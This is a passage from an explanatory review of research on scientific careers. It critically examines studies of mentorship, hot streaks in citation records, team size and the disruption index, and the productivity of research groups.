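| Stars as a share of those who stay | 8.3% | 12.5% |

A student who joined the big group had the same chance of becoming a star as one who joined the small group, but a lower chance of staying. As a result, the big group's remaining students look better on average and include a larger share of stars.

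In Xing and colleagues' figures for everyone who started, including those who later dropped out, students from small groups had more citations a year in all three fields. The higher average among survivors from big groups therefore doesn't mean that a typical student gains by joining one. In neuroscience, students from small groups were also slightly more likely to train any given number of people. In chemistry and physics, however, students from big groups were more likely to train more than about five people. Survivor sampling can't explain that result, because these figures include the dropouts. Big groups might prepare people better for running big groups, or might attract students who want to run one.

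Xing and colleagues think students in big groups are less likely to stay in academia because they get less attention from their mentors. In big groups, students who stayed had written more papers with their mentor during training than students who left, but in small groups there was no noticeable difference. Students of mentors who published a lot were also less likely to stay. These findings fit the idea that busy mentors have little time for each student, but mentors may also choose to write papers with the students who seem most promising.

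The data could also exaggerate the difference in survival. Like Liénard and colleagues, Xing and colleagues used the Academic Family Tree. Ke, Liang and colleagues (2021), who prepared the data for research in *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations*, warn that users supply the entries and that the people listed may not be representative. For example, two mentors might each train ten students and each have four who stay in academia. If users list all ten of one mentor's students, that group has a survival rate of 40%. If they list only five of the other mentor's students, the four who stayed and one who left, that group seems to have five members and a survival rate of 80%. Such incomplete lists would make small groups look better than they are.

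Xing and colleagues tried to limit this problem by studying the three best-covered fields and adjusting for mentors' productivity and citations. The adjustment helps if famous mentors have fuller lists, but it doesn't correct for differences in how complete the lists of equally famous mentors are. Some of those who left may also have chosen to leave.

### Moving away from a mentor's topics

Ma and colleagues found that the most successful students worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them.

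The second result is partly arithmetic. Someone who writes five papers with a mentor and five without has written half their papers with the mentor. If they then write 90 more with other people, the share falls to 5%. A low share can therefore result from a long, productive career as well as cause one.

In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured independence more finely, using over 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they drew a network of both people's papers and linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both. Papers on the same subject tend to cluster in such a network, so they treated each large cluster as a topic. They divided the topics into the mentor's primary topics (where the mentor had published most), the mentor's secondary topics, and new topics (where only the student had published).

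Xing and colleagues measured the distance between a mentor and a student as the average number of links on the shortest path between their papers in a citation network. Students' citations rose with distance up to a point and then fell. Because citation habits might distort the network, the researchers repeated the analysis with a measure based on the text of titles and abstracts, and found the same pattern.

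The most-cited fifth of students usually combined some of their mentor's topics with new ones. Those who eventually overtook their mentors had often started in the mentor's secondary topics. In chemistry, 37% of all students had more impact than their mentor in the secondary topics but not the primary ones, while only 1% had more impact in the primary topics alone.

Much of this contrast follows from the definitions, so it is weaker evidence for avoiding a mentor's main subject than it looks. Primary topics are those where the mentor has written the most papers, and Xing and colleagues added up citations over all of a person's papers on a topic. A mentor's total is therefore much harder to overtake on a primary topic than on one the mentor wrote about occasionally.

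The effect of distance is also uncertain. Everyone in the data had published at least 20 papers, and the main regressions covered only people with careers of 30 years or more. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count students who tried to become independent early and then left academia. If there were many, moving far from a mentor's topics is riskier than it appears. Success could also lead to independence, because a well-known researcher finds it easier to get money for a new subject. Even the full model, which included productivity, career length and the mentor's citations as well as distance, explained only 16 to 20% of the variation in students' impact.

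Most of the seemingly conflicting findings about writing papers with a mentor fit together once we account for timing. In the study of group size, students who wrote more papers with their mentor during training later had more citations and more students. In the study of independence, chemists and neuroscientists who kept writing papers with their mentor after their first five years had less impact. Physicists were an exception, since those who wrote many papers with their mentor in the first five years also had less impact later. Sharing collaborators with the mentor went with higher impact in all three fields. Students may benefit from working closely with a mentor at first and from meeting the mentor's colleagues, but staying dependent for too long may hold them back or be a sign that they haven't developed ideas of their own.

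### When a co-author counts as a mentor

Genealogies record official supervisors, but people also learn from other senior colleagues. Co-authorship is the easiest sign of such relationships to find in publication databases. A 2019 study by Li and colleagues, cited by the group-size researchers, found that junior researchers who wrote papers with top scientists had a lasting advantage over those who did not. Top scientists may teach junior co-authors a great deal or introduce them to useful people, but they can also choose whom to work with, so an early paper with one may simply show that the junior researcher was already promising.

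AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan (2019), in *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations*, show how much can go wrong when researchers treat co-authorship as mentorship. They classed scientists as junior for the first seven years after their first paper and senior after that. They counted a senior scientist as a mentor to any junior scientist in the same discipline and at the same American institution with whom they had written a paper, which produced 2.5 million pairs.

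They measured the quality of mentorship by the mentors' average yearly citations before the first joint paper. They measured later impact by how often other researchers cited the papers that junior scientists went on to write without their mentors. After matching junior scientists on factors including discipline, gender, year, university rank and number of mentors, they claimed that better-cited mentors *caused* later impact to rise by up to 36%.

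The data can't support this claim. A co-author may have supplied a sample or run a statistical test without giving any advice. Under the seven-year rule, a postdoc in year eight counts as the mentor of a colleague in year six, even if the colleague taught the postdoc how to do the experiment. The measure also misses mentors who never wrote a paper with the person they helped. Ke and colleagues call co-authorship an indirect signal partly for that reason, and partly because mentorship can begin long before anyone publishes.

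Selection is just as serious a problem. AlShebli and colleagues did not match junior scientists on the quality of their early work, so those who worked with highly cited colleagues may already have been better researchers. Highly cited scientists also tend to work in highly cited subfields, and a junior co-author who stays in the same subfield will get more citations for that reason alone. The study matched scientists by discipline, but disciplines as broad as biology or medicine do little to correct for this.

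AlShebli and colleagues nevertheless compared male and female mentors and recommended changing policies that encourage women to mentor women. Those comparisons also rely on co-authorship and citations, so they have the same faults and are not a sound basis for mentoring policy.

Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, asked holders of career development awards from the US National Institutes of Health about their mentors, which avoids having to guess from author lists who helped whom. The award holders reported relying on several mentors besides their main adviser. Mentors who helped with research were associated with publications and grants, while help with careers and personal difficulties came more often from others, such as coaches and people who made introductions. These are the award holders' own accounts, and successful people may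 be more inclined to credit their mentors. Everyone in the study had already won a competitive award, so their answers can't show whether people without such mentors were less likely to win one.

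## Do researchers have periods of unusually good work, and can they be foreseen?

Doctoral universities, workplaces and mentors may help explain why some researchers do better than others, but a researcher's work can also be better in some years than in others. Einstein, for example, made four revolutionary discoveries in 1905. A hot streak is a limited period in which a person's work has clearly more impact than usual.

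Hot streaks are compatible with the random-impact rule, under which a researcher's top paper can come at any point. A researcher's best papers could come close together, but at a random time. Nobody could then predict when they would appear, but anyone who saw one would know that the others were close in time.

### How closely top papers cluster

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (*Nature*, 2018) covers 20,040 scientists with at least 15 papers and careers of at least 20 years. It compares the real order of each scientist's papers with a shuffled order. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive in the real order as in the shuffled one.

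This effect is modest. In a shuffled career of 50 papers, the top two are neighbours 4% of the time, and multiplying that by 1.57 gives about 6%. Long runs of good papers differ more from chance. The researchers estimated that runs of 20 papers, all with more impact than the scientist's own median paper, were about 20 times as common in real careers as in shuffled ones. They found similar clustering among artists, using auction prices to measure impact, and among film directors, using audience ratings.

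*Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (Higashide, Miura and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the clustering in a different database. Among 100,000 researchers with at least 30 papers over at least 20 years, each person's five most-cited papers tended to be close together. *Team careers in science* (2024) reports the same for groups of scientists who keep publishing together. The clustering is therefore well established, but estimates of how many researchers have hot streaks, and how long the streaks last, depend much more on the method.

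### A model with two levels

The 2018 study explains the clustering with a simple model, in which a researcher works at one of two levels:

Γ(*t*) = ΓH from the start of the hot streak to its end

Γ(*t*) = Γ₀ at all other times

Here Γ(*t*) is the average logarithm of the number of citations that the researcher's papers written at time *t* have after ten years. Γ₀ is the researcher's usual level, and ΓH is the raised level. Individual papers vary randomly around the current level. This is essentially the Q-model with a *Q* that rises for a few years and then falls back.

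To test the model, the researchers simulated careers with Γ₀ = 3, ΓH = 4 and a four-year streak starting at a random point. With these settings, a typical paper has about 20 citations (e³) in normal years and 55 (e⁴) during the streak. Luck still matters a great deal, because one standard deviation of luck multiplies a paper's citations by about 3.7. A paper from the streak has more citations than one of the same person's ordinary papers about 71% of the time.

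The simulated careers had both features found in the real ones. Suppose a streak covers 10 of a researcher's 50 papers, or 20%. With the same settings, the top paper falls within the streak about 58% of the time. The second-best paper often does too, so the two tend to be close together. But the streak can start anywhere, so the top paper can also be anywhere. In simulated careers with a constant level, the top papers came at random times but did not cluster.

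To find hot streaks in real careers, the researchers smoothed each scientist's record by replacing each paper's log citations with the average over a window of neighbouring papers (10% of the career or five papers, whichever was larger). They then fitted a line that could step up and down at most three times, with a penalty for each extra streak. A raised stretch counted as a hot streak if it lasted at least five papers and stood out from the ordinary variation in the smoothed record.

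By this method, 90% of scientists had at least one hot streak, and 68% of those had only one. Streaks most often lasted about 3.7 years, although the median was 4.8 because some were much longer. A streak was equally likely to start at any paper in a scientist's career. Scientists wrote no more papers during a streak than in a randomly placed period of the same length, and afterwards their average impact returned to about its earlier level.

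The researchers also considered streaks that build up or fade gradually. If a breakthrough led to weaker and weaker follow-ups, for example, the biggest hit would usually come first. In real careers the top hits came in random order, which fitted sudden steps better than any of the five gradual shapes they tried. But this rules out gradual streaks only if everyone's streaks have the same shape. If some people's streaks fade while others' build up, the order across all careers could still look random.

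### Streaks that the method creates

Higashide and colleagues' main criticism is that smoothing can turn a single hit into a streak. Suppose someone writes 50 papers, and 49 of them get 10 citations each while one gets 1,000. The smoothing window is five papers wide, so the hit raises five successive averages. On the log scale, each rises from the equivalent of 10 citations to about 25. The smoothed record then shows a rise lasting five papers, which is long enough to count as a hot streak, although only one paper was unusual.

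Higashide and colleagues tested this by fitting a simplified version of the model to 500 researchers with different window sizes. Wider windows produced longer streaks, and the most common streak length matched the window size. When they fitted the model to unsmoothed citations, only about 30% of researchers had a hot streak, and the lengths varied much more. The figures of 90% and about four years therefore depend heavily on the choice of window. The 30% is also uncertain, because citation counts are so noisy that a fit without smoothing may miss real streaks.

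They also searched for streaks directly, by looking for runs of five consecutive papers in which at least three were in the top tenth of the researcher's own work. About 35% of the researchers had at least one such run, but some runs will occur by luck. If a career's papers were randomly ordered, the chance of at least one run would be about 12% with 50 papers and nearly 30% with 100. We therefore can't take 35% as the share of researchers who went through a period of better work.

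The two methods often disagree about whether a particular scientist had a hot streak in particular years. The smoothed model found only about half of the runs that the direct search found, and only 19% of the model's streaks matched one of those runs. Some disagreement is natural, since a general rise in quality need not put three papers in a person's top tenth.

The studies also disagree about when runs of hits occur. In the one that searched for runs directly, single hits were spread evenly over careers, but runs were more common near the beginning and the end. Shuffling the papers removed this pattern. Of the 45 fields with enough data, 21 had both peaks and 18 had only the early one.

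The early peak may come from the choice of sample, as Higashide and colleagues acknowledge. The sample included only people who had published for at least 20 years, and a run of successes during a doctorate or first job makes it easier to stay in research. The peak is therefore weak evidence that young researchers are more likely than others to have a hot streak.

### Many papers from one project

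A run of highly cited papers may also come from a single piece of work. A large clinical trial might produce one paper on the main results, another on side effects and a third on a subgroup of patients. If many doctors use the trial, all three will be highly cited, and everyone named on them will seem to have had an excellent year. The same can happen with a new instrument or dataset.

This appears to be common in Higashide and colleagues' data. In 65% of the runs of hits, the researcher wrote at least three of the five papers with the same co-author. In 40%, at least one paper had ten or more authors. Runs of hits were about ten times as likely as other stretches to include a paper with more than 100 authors. They also covered fewer topics, and the main topic was more often one the researcher had worked on before.

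Citations to related papers also rise together. Someone who reads one paper in a series will often find the others in its reference list and cite them too, and when a subject becomes popular, all the papers on it gain citations. Five highly cited papers from one project are therefore closer to one success than to five separate successes.

### Exploring, then focusing

If hot streaks began with a recognisable sign, an employer or funder might be able to spot one early. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues looked for such a sign in the topics people worked on (*Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, 2021), using the same 20,040 scientists and dating the streaks with the two-level model.

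They first sorted each scientist's papers into topics, by linking papers that cited the same sources and treating each cluster of linked papers as a topic. They then measured how widely a scientist's work was spread, using entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …) / log *n*

Here *p*₁ is the share of papers on the first topic, *p*₂ the share on the second, and so on, and *n* is the number of papers. Dividing by log *n* makes the result run from 0 to 1. The table shows examples for a scientist who writes eight papers.

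| How the eight papers are spread | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All on one topic | 0 |
| Seven on one topic, one on another | 0.18 |
| Two on each of four topics | 0.67 |
| Each on a different topic | 1 |

Scientists tended to work on an unusually wide range of topics before a hot streak and an unusually narrow range during it. Before his streak, the chemist John Fenn worked on subjects as different as hot surfaces and paired molecules. He then concentrated on electrospray ionisation, and the work he published on it late in life won him a Nobel Prize. The entropy of his topics, a measure of their variety, was 0.55 before the streak and 0.25 during it.

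Liu and colleagues then divided careers into episodes of exploration, when a scientist's entropy was above their own average, and episodes of focus, when it was below. A streak was more likely than usual to start when a scientist moved from exploration to focus. It was less likely than usual to start during exploration that did not lead to focus, or during focus that did not follow exploration. The same was true of artists and film directors.

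When scientists switched from exploration to focus, the chance that a hot streak was starting was about 8.7%, compared with 7.3% at an average point, a relative increase of 19.2%. A funder who backed everyone who had just narrowed their research would do only slightly better than one who ignored topics altogether.

Scientists also worked in smaller teams than usual before a streak and in larger ones during it, often with new collaborators. This might be because small teams are better for trying out ideas and large ones for developing them. But scientists who have just had a promising result also find it easier to attract collaborators, which could explain the larger teams.

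The same doubt applies to focus. A chemist who tries several techniques and finds one that works will naturally write the next few papers about it. The discovery would then cause both the focus and the citations, and telling other chemists to narrow their research would not produce discoveries. The method may also exaggerate the link. It counts papers that cite the same sources as one topic, and papers from one project tend to share sources and to do well together. A successful project that leads to several papers can therefore look like both focus and a hot streak, even if the researcher's general ability has not changed.

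Liu and colleagues also built a model that predicted which of a scientist's earlier topics would become the focus of the streak. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 64% for choosing the topic of the last paper before the streak. But the team applied it only to scientists known to have had a streak, at a known date, so it does not predict who will have a streak or when it will start.

### Other possible causes

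Liu and colleagues tested six other explanations for why streaks begin. None of them accounted for the pattern.

| Possible cause | What they found |
|---|---|
| One breakthrough leads to several papers | The most-cited paper was as likely to come after the second most-cited as before it |
| A new research direction | Scientists were no more likely than usual to start a new topic |
| Prominent collaborators | The most prominent co-authors had about the usual h-index |
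| A move to another institution | Moves were less common than usual during a streak |
| New funding | Scientists received about the usual number of grants and amount of money |
| A topic that later becomes popular | Changes in the topics' impact were too small to explain the streaks |

The test of the first explanation is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the first paper on a breakthrough will be the most cited. Researchers often cite a later paper instead, because it describes an improved method, provides software or reviews the subject. A single project could therefore produce a whole streak with its most cited papers in either order.

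The funding test also has limits. Liu and colleagues matched scientists to grants by surname, first initial and institution, which will sometimes pick the wrong person or miss a grant. They looked for new grants around the start of a streak, but a grant may take several years to lead to papers. Streaks may also have different causes for different scientists, such as a grant, a new colleague or a lucky observation, and each cause might be too rare to show up in averages across thousands of careers.

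All six tests, like the finding about focus, rely on the two-level model's dates for the streaks. If many of those streaks are really single hits, the results partly describe what scientists do around the time of one successful paper. Liu and colleagues repeated their main analysis in six broad disciplines and with other ways of measuring topics, and got the same result each time, but those checks do not address the problem with the dates.

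### Judging someone by their best recent years

Researchers can identify hot streaks only long after they happen. The studies used citations from the ten years after publication and needed papers from before and after a streak to locate its start and end. An employer has to decide much sooner. If a paper takes two years to attract attention and hiring takes another year, a 3.7-year streak that began with that paper will have about eight months left when the researcher starts the job.

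Projecting someone's best recent years into the future can therefore lead to large overestimates. Suppose a researcher's papers usually have 20 citations after ten years, but those from the past three years are on course for 55. If this is a four-year streak, only one good year remains. With the same number of papers every year, the average over the next ten years would be about 24 citations per paper, less than half of what the recent papers suggest.

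We can't tell from the recent papers alone whether this is a hot streak, because someone whose usual level is 55 would have the same three years. The high level is more likely to last if the earlier papers were also on course for about 55. If they were closer to 20, a streak or good luck is more likely. This is one reason career-long records may predict physicists' success better than recent ones. However, a lasting improvement is also possible, especially in a young researcher who has just finished training.

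New graduates have no earlier record for comparison, so three excellent papers from a doctorate might reflect a high usual standard of work, an early streak, a successful laboratory project or luck. An employer could ask what the graduate contributed to each paper and look for good work on a second problem, even if unpublished.

The opposite mistake is to expect a hot streak from someone who has not had one yet. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* warns that forecasts may underestimate people whose streak is still to come. If 90% of scientists really had one, a good researcher with an ordinary record at mid-career would have a fair chance of a streak later. But if the share is closer to the 30% in the unsmoothed data, most such researchers will never have one, and it is better to forecast that they will continue at their usual level.

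## Is research better done in teams or alone?

Employers and funders judge individuals, but most papers now have several authors. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) covers 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million US patents. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Over the same period, the share of social science papers written by teams rose from 17.5% to 51.5%. Teams also grew in mathematics and economics, which need little expensive equipment, so equipment can't fully explain the trend. The rising number of researchers accounts for only about 9% of the growth of teams in science and engineering.

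### The citation advantage of teams

Wuchty and colleagues divided the average citations of papers with two or more authors by the average citations of solo papers. A ratio of 2 means team papers had twice as many citations on average.

| Field | Authors per paper, late 1950s | Authors per paper, late 1990s | Citation ratio, late 1950s | Citation ratio, late 1990s | Late 1990s, without self-citations |
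|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.05 | 3.10 | 2.87 |
| Biology | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| Chemistry | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.33 | 1.86 | 1.67 |
| Mathematics | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.54 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Computer science | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 1.48 | 1.40 |
| Economics | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 1.60 |

By the late 1990s, teams were ahead in all these fields, although their lead in mathematics had shrunk. In the 1950s, solo authors in science and engineering were more likely than teams to write the most highly cited papers, but by the late 1990s a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

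Authors often cite their own work, so a paper with more authors may receive more self-citations. To correct for this, Wuchty and colleagues removed every citation between papers that shared an author's name. The ratios fell slightly, and the teams' lead shrank by a larger proportion. In chemistry the lead fell from 86% to 67%, so self-citation accounted for more than a fifth of the original lead. It accounted for about a sixth in computer science and almost none in economics.

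Larger teams also reach larger audiences. Five authors can present a paper at five departments and recommend it to five sets of colleagues. The correction doesn't remove those colleagues' citations, so the effects of publicity and quality can't be separated in the data. Teams may also write different kinds of paper than solo authors do. In the category for general journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, the ratio was nearly 14, probably because the articles differed in type as well as quality.

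The comparison also doesn't adjust for team size. In the late 1990s, the average team paper in medicine had about 4.9 authors and 3.1 times the citations of a solo paper. If those citations are divided equally, each author gets about 63% as many as a solo author. In computer science the figure is about half. A higher impact per paper therefore doesn't necessarily mean a higher impact per researcher. Teams may still use researchers' time well, because each member may have spent much less time on the paper than a solo author would.

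### Do small teams have newer ideas?

Citation counts don't show whether a paper changes the direction of research. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), tried to measure this with the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had designed for patents, as *In search of innovative potential* (2024) recounts. The idea is that if a paper replaces earlier work, later authors will cite it without citing the sources it built on. If it refines earlier work, they will cite it together with those sources. The index is:

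*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *n*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. If 12 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 4 cite both, and 24 cite only its references, then *D* = (12 − 4) / (12 + 4 + 24) = 0.20, and the paper counts as mildly disruptive.

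A study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products found that small teams produced more disruptive work than large ones. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

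Solo authors may work on different subjects, so Wu and colleagues also compared papers by the same scientist. About two thirds of the relationship remained, but it was tiny in absolute terms. Each additional co-author lowered the score by 0.00018, so going from two people to ten would lower it by about 0.0014. Most scores lie very close to zero, so even a change this small can move a paper a long way up or down a ranking. The relationship also did not hold consistently in engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the data included only journals.

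A low score doesn't mean the work is poor. One example in the 2017 version is the paper in which Wolfgang Ketterle and colleagues produced a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter theorists had predicted long before. Later authors nearly always cite the paper together with its sources, so it counts as developing existing ideas, but Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

### The dispute over the index

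The index depends heavily on the length of the reference list. Suppose the invented paper cites one more reference, a popular textbook. Three of the 12 later papers that cite the paper but none of its original references also cite the textbook, so they move from *n*ᵢ to *n*ⱼ. Another 160 papers cite the textbook but not the paper, which raises *n*ₖ from 24 to 184. *D* falls from 0.20 to (9 − 7) / (9 + 7 + 184) = 0.01, although the paper's findings and its 16 citations are the same.

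This matters because larger teams write longer reference lists. The lists have also grown over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, and calls the resulting growth in total citations "citation inflation". To test its effect, the paper uses *PNAS*, which for some years published its longer articles online only. Articles in the two formats had similar team sizes and citation counts, but the longer ones had 39% more references. Their disruption scores were closer to zero, and the additional references accounted for the whole difference.

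Petersen and colleagues compared team sizes across 7.8 million articles, adjusting for references and citations. Teams of 25 did better than teams of 2 by 0.09 standard deviations.

Missing data cause another problem. If a database lists no references for a paper, *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that such records produced a widely reported decline in disruption since the mid-twentieth century. A reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), objects that a fifth of the first paper's sample consisted of editorials, obituaries, reviews and other items that rarely have references, and that the decline persists in the first paper's statistical model. The same records could also distort comparisons between small and large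 teams, since people often write editorials and obituaries alone. But they can't fully explain the advantage of small teams, because it also appears among papers with at least five references.

In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the original finding that small teams score higher on disruption. Petersen and colleagues had disputed it using only citations from the first five years. Lin and colleagues ran the same model and also found that larger teams scored higher after five years, but small teams scored higher when they counted citations over ten years or more. They found the same reversal when they followed a single set of papers from 2005, so differences between generations of papers didn't cause it. They attribute the reversal to papers by small teams taking longer to be recognised.

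*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), which covers 47 million papers, is the most recent challenge to the finding that small teams produce more disruptive work. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from team papers until teams of every size had reference lists as short as those of solo authors. Larger teams then scored higher on disruption for every citation period from 2 to 30 years, so the length of that period can't fully explain why studies disagree.

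But the deletions introduce their own bias. When a later paper cites a team's paper together with a deleted reference, that later paper moves from *n*ⱼ to *n*ᵢ, which makes the team's paper look more disruptive. Large teams lose the most references, so their scores rise the most. In effect, the method creates the kind of missing data that critics of the index complain about. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references raises scores and say that the exercise doesn't identify a cause.

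They also propose a new index, which applies the same formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. Average scores on the new index rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. To check the index, they tested how often it ranked a celebrated paper, such as one that won a Nobel Prize, above an ordinary one. It did so 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the list of celebrated papers, compared with 26 to 79% for the original index.

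This is less convincing than it looks, because the new index gives higher scores to papers with more citations. Suppose two papers cite the same source, a tenth of the papers citing each one also cite that source, and 100 other papers cite only the source. If one paper has 1,000 citations, it scores (900 − 100) / (900 + 100 + 100) = 0.73. If the other has 10, it scores (9 − 1) / (9 + 1 + 100) = 0.07. Celebrated papers and papers by large teams both have many citations, so citation counts might explain the index's success, though Huang and Xie show that the number of references can't.

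Whether the relationship is positive or negative therefore depends on the measure, and under the original index it is very small, so team size is a poor guide to whether a researcher's work is original.

### Reading one person's contribution from joint work

Teams also make it harder to compare individuals. Suppose four researchers each write two papers a year alone, then start working together and write six a year, with all four as authors on every paper. Each researcher's annual count rises from two to six if every author gets full credit (full counting), but falls to 1.5 if they split the credit equally (fractional counting).

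| | Working alone | Working as a team |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year by all four together | 8 | 6 |
| Papers per person, full counting | 2 | 6 |
| Papers per person, fractional counting | 2 | 1.5 |

Working as a team, the four researchers together produce a quarter fewer papers than they would alone, but each one's publication list grows three times as fast. The team could still be worthwhile if its papers were better. Each paper would need a third more impact to make up for the lost ones, which is less than the average citation advantage of teams in computer science. An employer who gives every coauthor full credit for each paper will reward the four for teaming up whether or not their papers improve.

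Fractional counting gives the correct total for the team, but it can't show who did the most. Author order sometimes can. In biology, the person who did most of the work usually comes first and the head of the laboratory last, but mathematicians and economists often list authors alphabetically. Roles within the team matter too. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022) reports that hierarchical teams raise the output of the people who lead them, while those in supporting roles publish less and get less credit. When the same researchers moved to teams that shared leadership more widely, they had more opportunities to lead and publish. A short publication list may therefore partly reflect someone's role.

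Another approach is to compare a person's results across many different teams. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) did this for 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They gave each person an individual level *a*, which represents the citation impact expected of that person's solo work, and modelled the impact of a paper by *n* authors as:

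*y* = *β*ₙ × [(*a*₁^ρ + *a*₂^ρ + … + *a*ₙ^ρ) / *n*]^(1/ρ)

Here *β*ₙ is the general benefit of working in a team of *n* people, and *ρ* determines whose level counts most. If *ρ* is 1, the bracket is the ordinary average. If *ρ* is very large, the strongest member determines the result, and if it is very negative, the weakest does. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that *ρ* is typically near −1, which gives the harmonic average and puts more weight on the weaker members. The table leaves out *β*ₙ to show the effect for teams of two.

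| Levels of the two authors | Ordinary average | Harmonic average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 and 36 | 20 | 7.2 |

Teams had a substantial advantage over solo authors, but it shrank as the gap between the members' levels grew. This may be why people in every field tended to work with others at a similar level. For the pair at 10 and 30, adding five to the weaker author's level would raise the result from 15 to 20, while adding five to the stronger author's level would raise it by only about half a point.

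The formula can also give an author's level, based on their coauthor's level and the impact of their joint papers. If an author at level 30 and a newcomer typically produce papers with an impact of 15, the newcomer's level is about 10. Ahmadpoor and Jones used this method to estimate all the authors' levels at the same time. Their measure predicted the impact of other papers, and election to the US National Academy of Sciences, better than existing measures did.

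That doesn't prove that weaker members hold a team back. Senior researchers may give their less ambitious projects to students, whose levels are low because they are just starting out. The method also works only if people change partners. If two researchers publish only with each other, no calculation based on their papers can separate one's level from the other's. New graduates who have written everything with a supervisor are close to this case.

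### Collaborators as an advantage

A researcher's network of co-authors may explain some of the differences in productivity that earlier studies attributed to other factors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, modelled how many papers scientists published, and how many of those were high-impact, taking their collaborators into account. Differences in networks explained most of the mid-career gap between men and women, and much of the advantage of researchers at prestigious institutions. Senior researchers seemed to pass some of the benefit on to junior collaborators, though it faded as the junior researchers grew older.

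Li and colleagues describe networks as a form of social capital, meaning useful relationships that some people have more of than others. But productive people also attract productive collaborators, so a network can be a result of success as well as a cause. Some of the apparent benefit of networks may also come from money, since richer universities fund more students and postdocs for professors to write with.

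*Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) followed the co-author networks of 35,708 physicists from the fifth to the fifteenth year of their careers. The most successful physicists started with co-authors who seldom worked with one another. Their networks then grew, and their co-authors increasingly wrote papers together. This could be good strategy, but it also happens when someone starts a research group, because students and postdocs in one laboratory often share papers. One of the paper's measures of success was leading a group, inferred from last-author papers. The paper also kept dividing the physicists into types only while the types differed in success, so the method built in some association between type and success.

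### Returns to group size

How best to divide a research budget depends partly on whether each additional group member adds as much as the previous one. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) asked 2,849 heads of biology groups at British universities how many people worked for them, and got usable answers from 398. The average group had 7.3 members including its leader, and the average leader had published 22 papers in the previous five years.

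Papers rose with group size to the power of 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48% more (2^0.57 ≈ 1.48). This looks like growing inefficiency, but a straight line fitted the data just as well as curves that allowed returns to diminish:

papers over five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × number of members besides the leader

| People in the group, including the leader | Papers over five years | Papers per person |
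|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 2.3 |

Each new member adds the same 1.9 papers, but papers per person fall as the group grows because the leader's 10.1 papers are spread over more people. Cook and colleagues conclude that leaders contribute more than other members, not that large groups work badly. But some of those 10.1 papers probably came from collaborations with other groups, since the average paper had 9.3 authors. When they counted only papers with the leader as first or last author, returns still diminished at nearly the same rate.

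The estimate of 1.9 is also uncertain. Cook and colleagues recorded group size on a single day but counted papers from five years, during which many groups must have grown or shrunk. This mismatch makes additional members look less productive than they are. But leaders who publish a lot also find it easier to recruit, which has the opposite effect. Group size explained less than 20% of the variation in the number of papers and only about 2% of the variation in how often others cited them.

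Taken at face value, the line implies that two groups of five would publish about 35 papers, compared with 27 for one group of ten. Two small groups need two leaders, who cost more than students or postdocs. Cook and colleagues calculate that funding more leaders would produce more papers unless other members each cost less than a fifth as much as a leader, which they think unlikely in Britain. Smaller groups may also suit students, who were more likely to stay in research if they trained in a small group. But Cook and colleagues expect the average quality of leaders to fall if more are appointed, because employers would have to go further down the list of applicants.

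## Can grades, references, interviews and panels pick out promising researchers?

Going further down a ranked list of applicants lowers the quality of appointments only if the ranking is roughly right. Universities, employers and funders rank applicants using test scores, grades, references, interviews and research proposals. Doctoral admissions provide some of the best evidence on how well these rankings work, because universities keep the application files and many of the students go on to publish.

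### Predicting which students will publish

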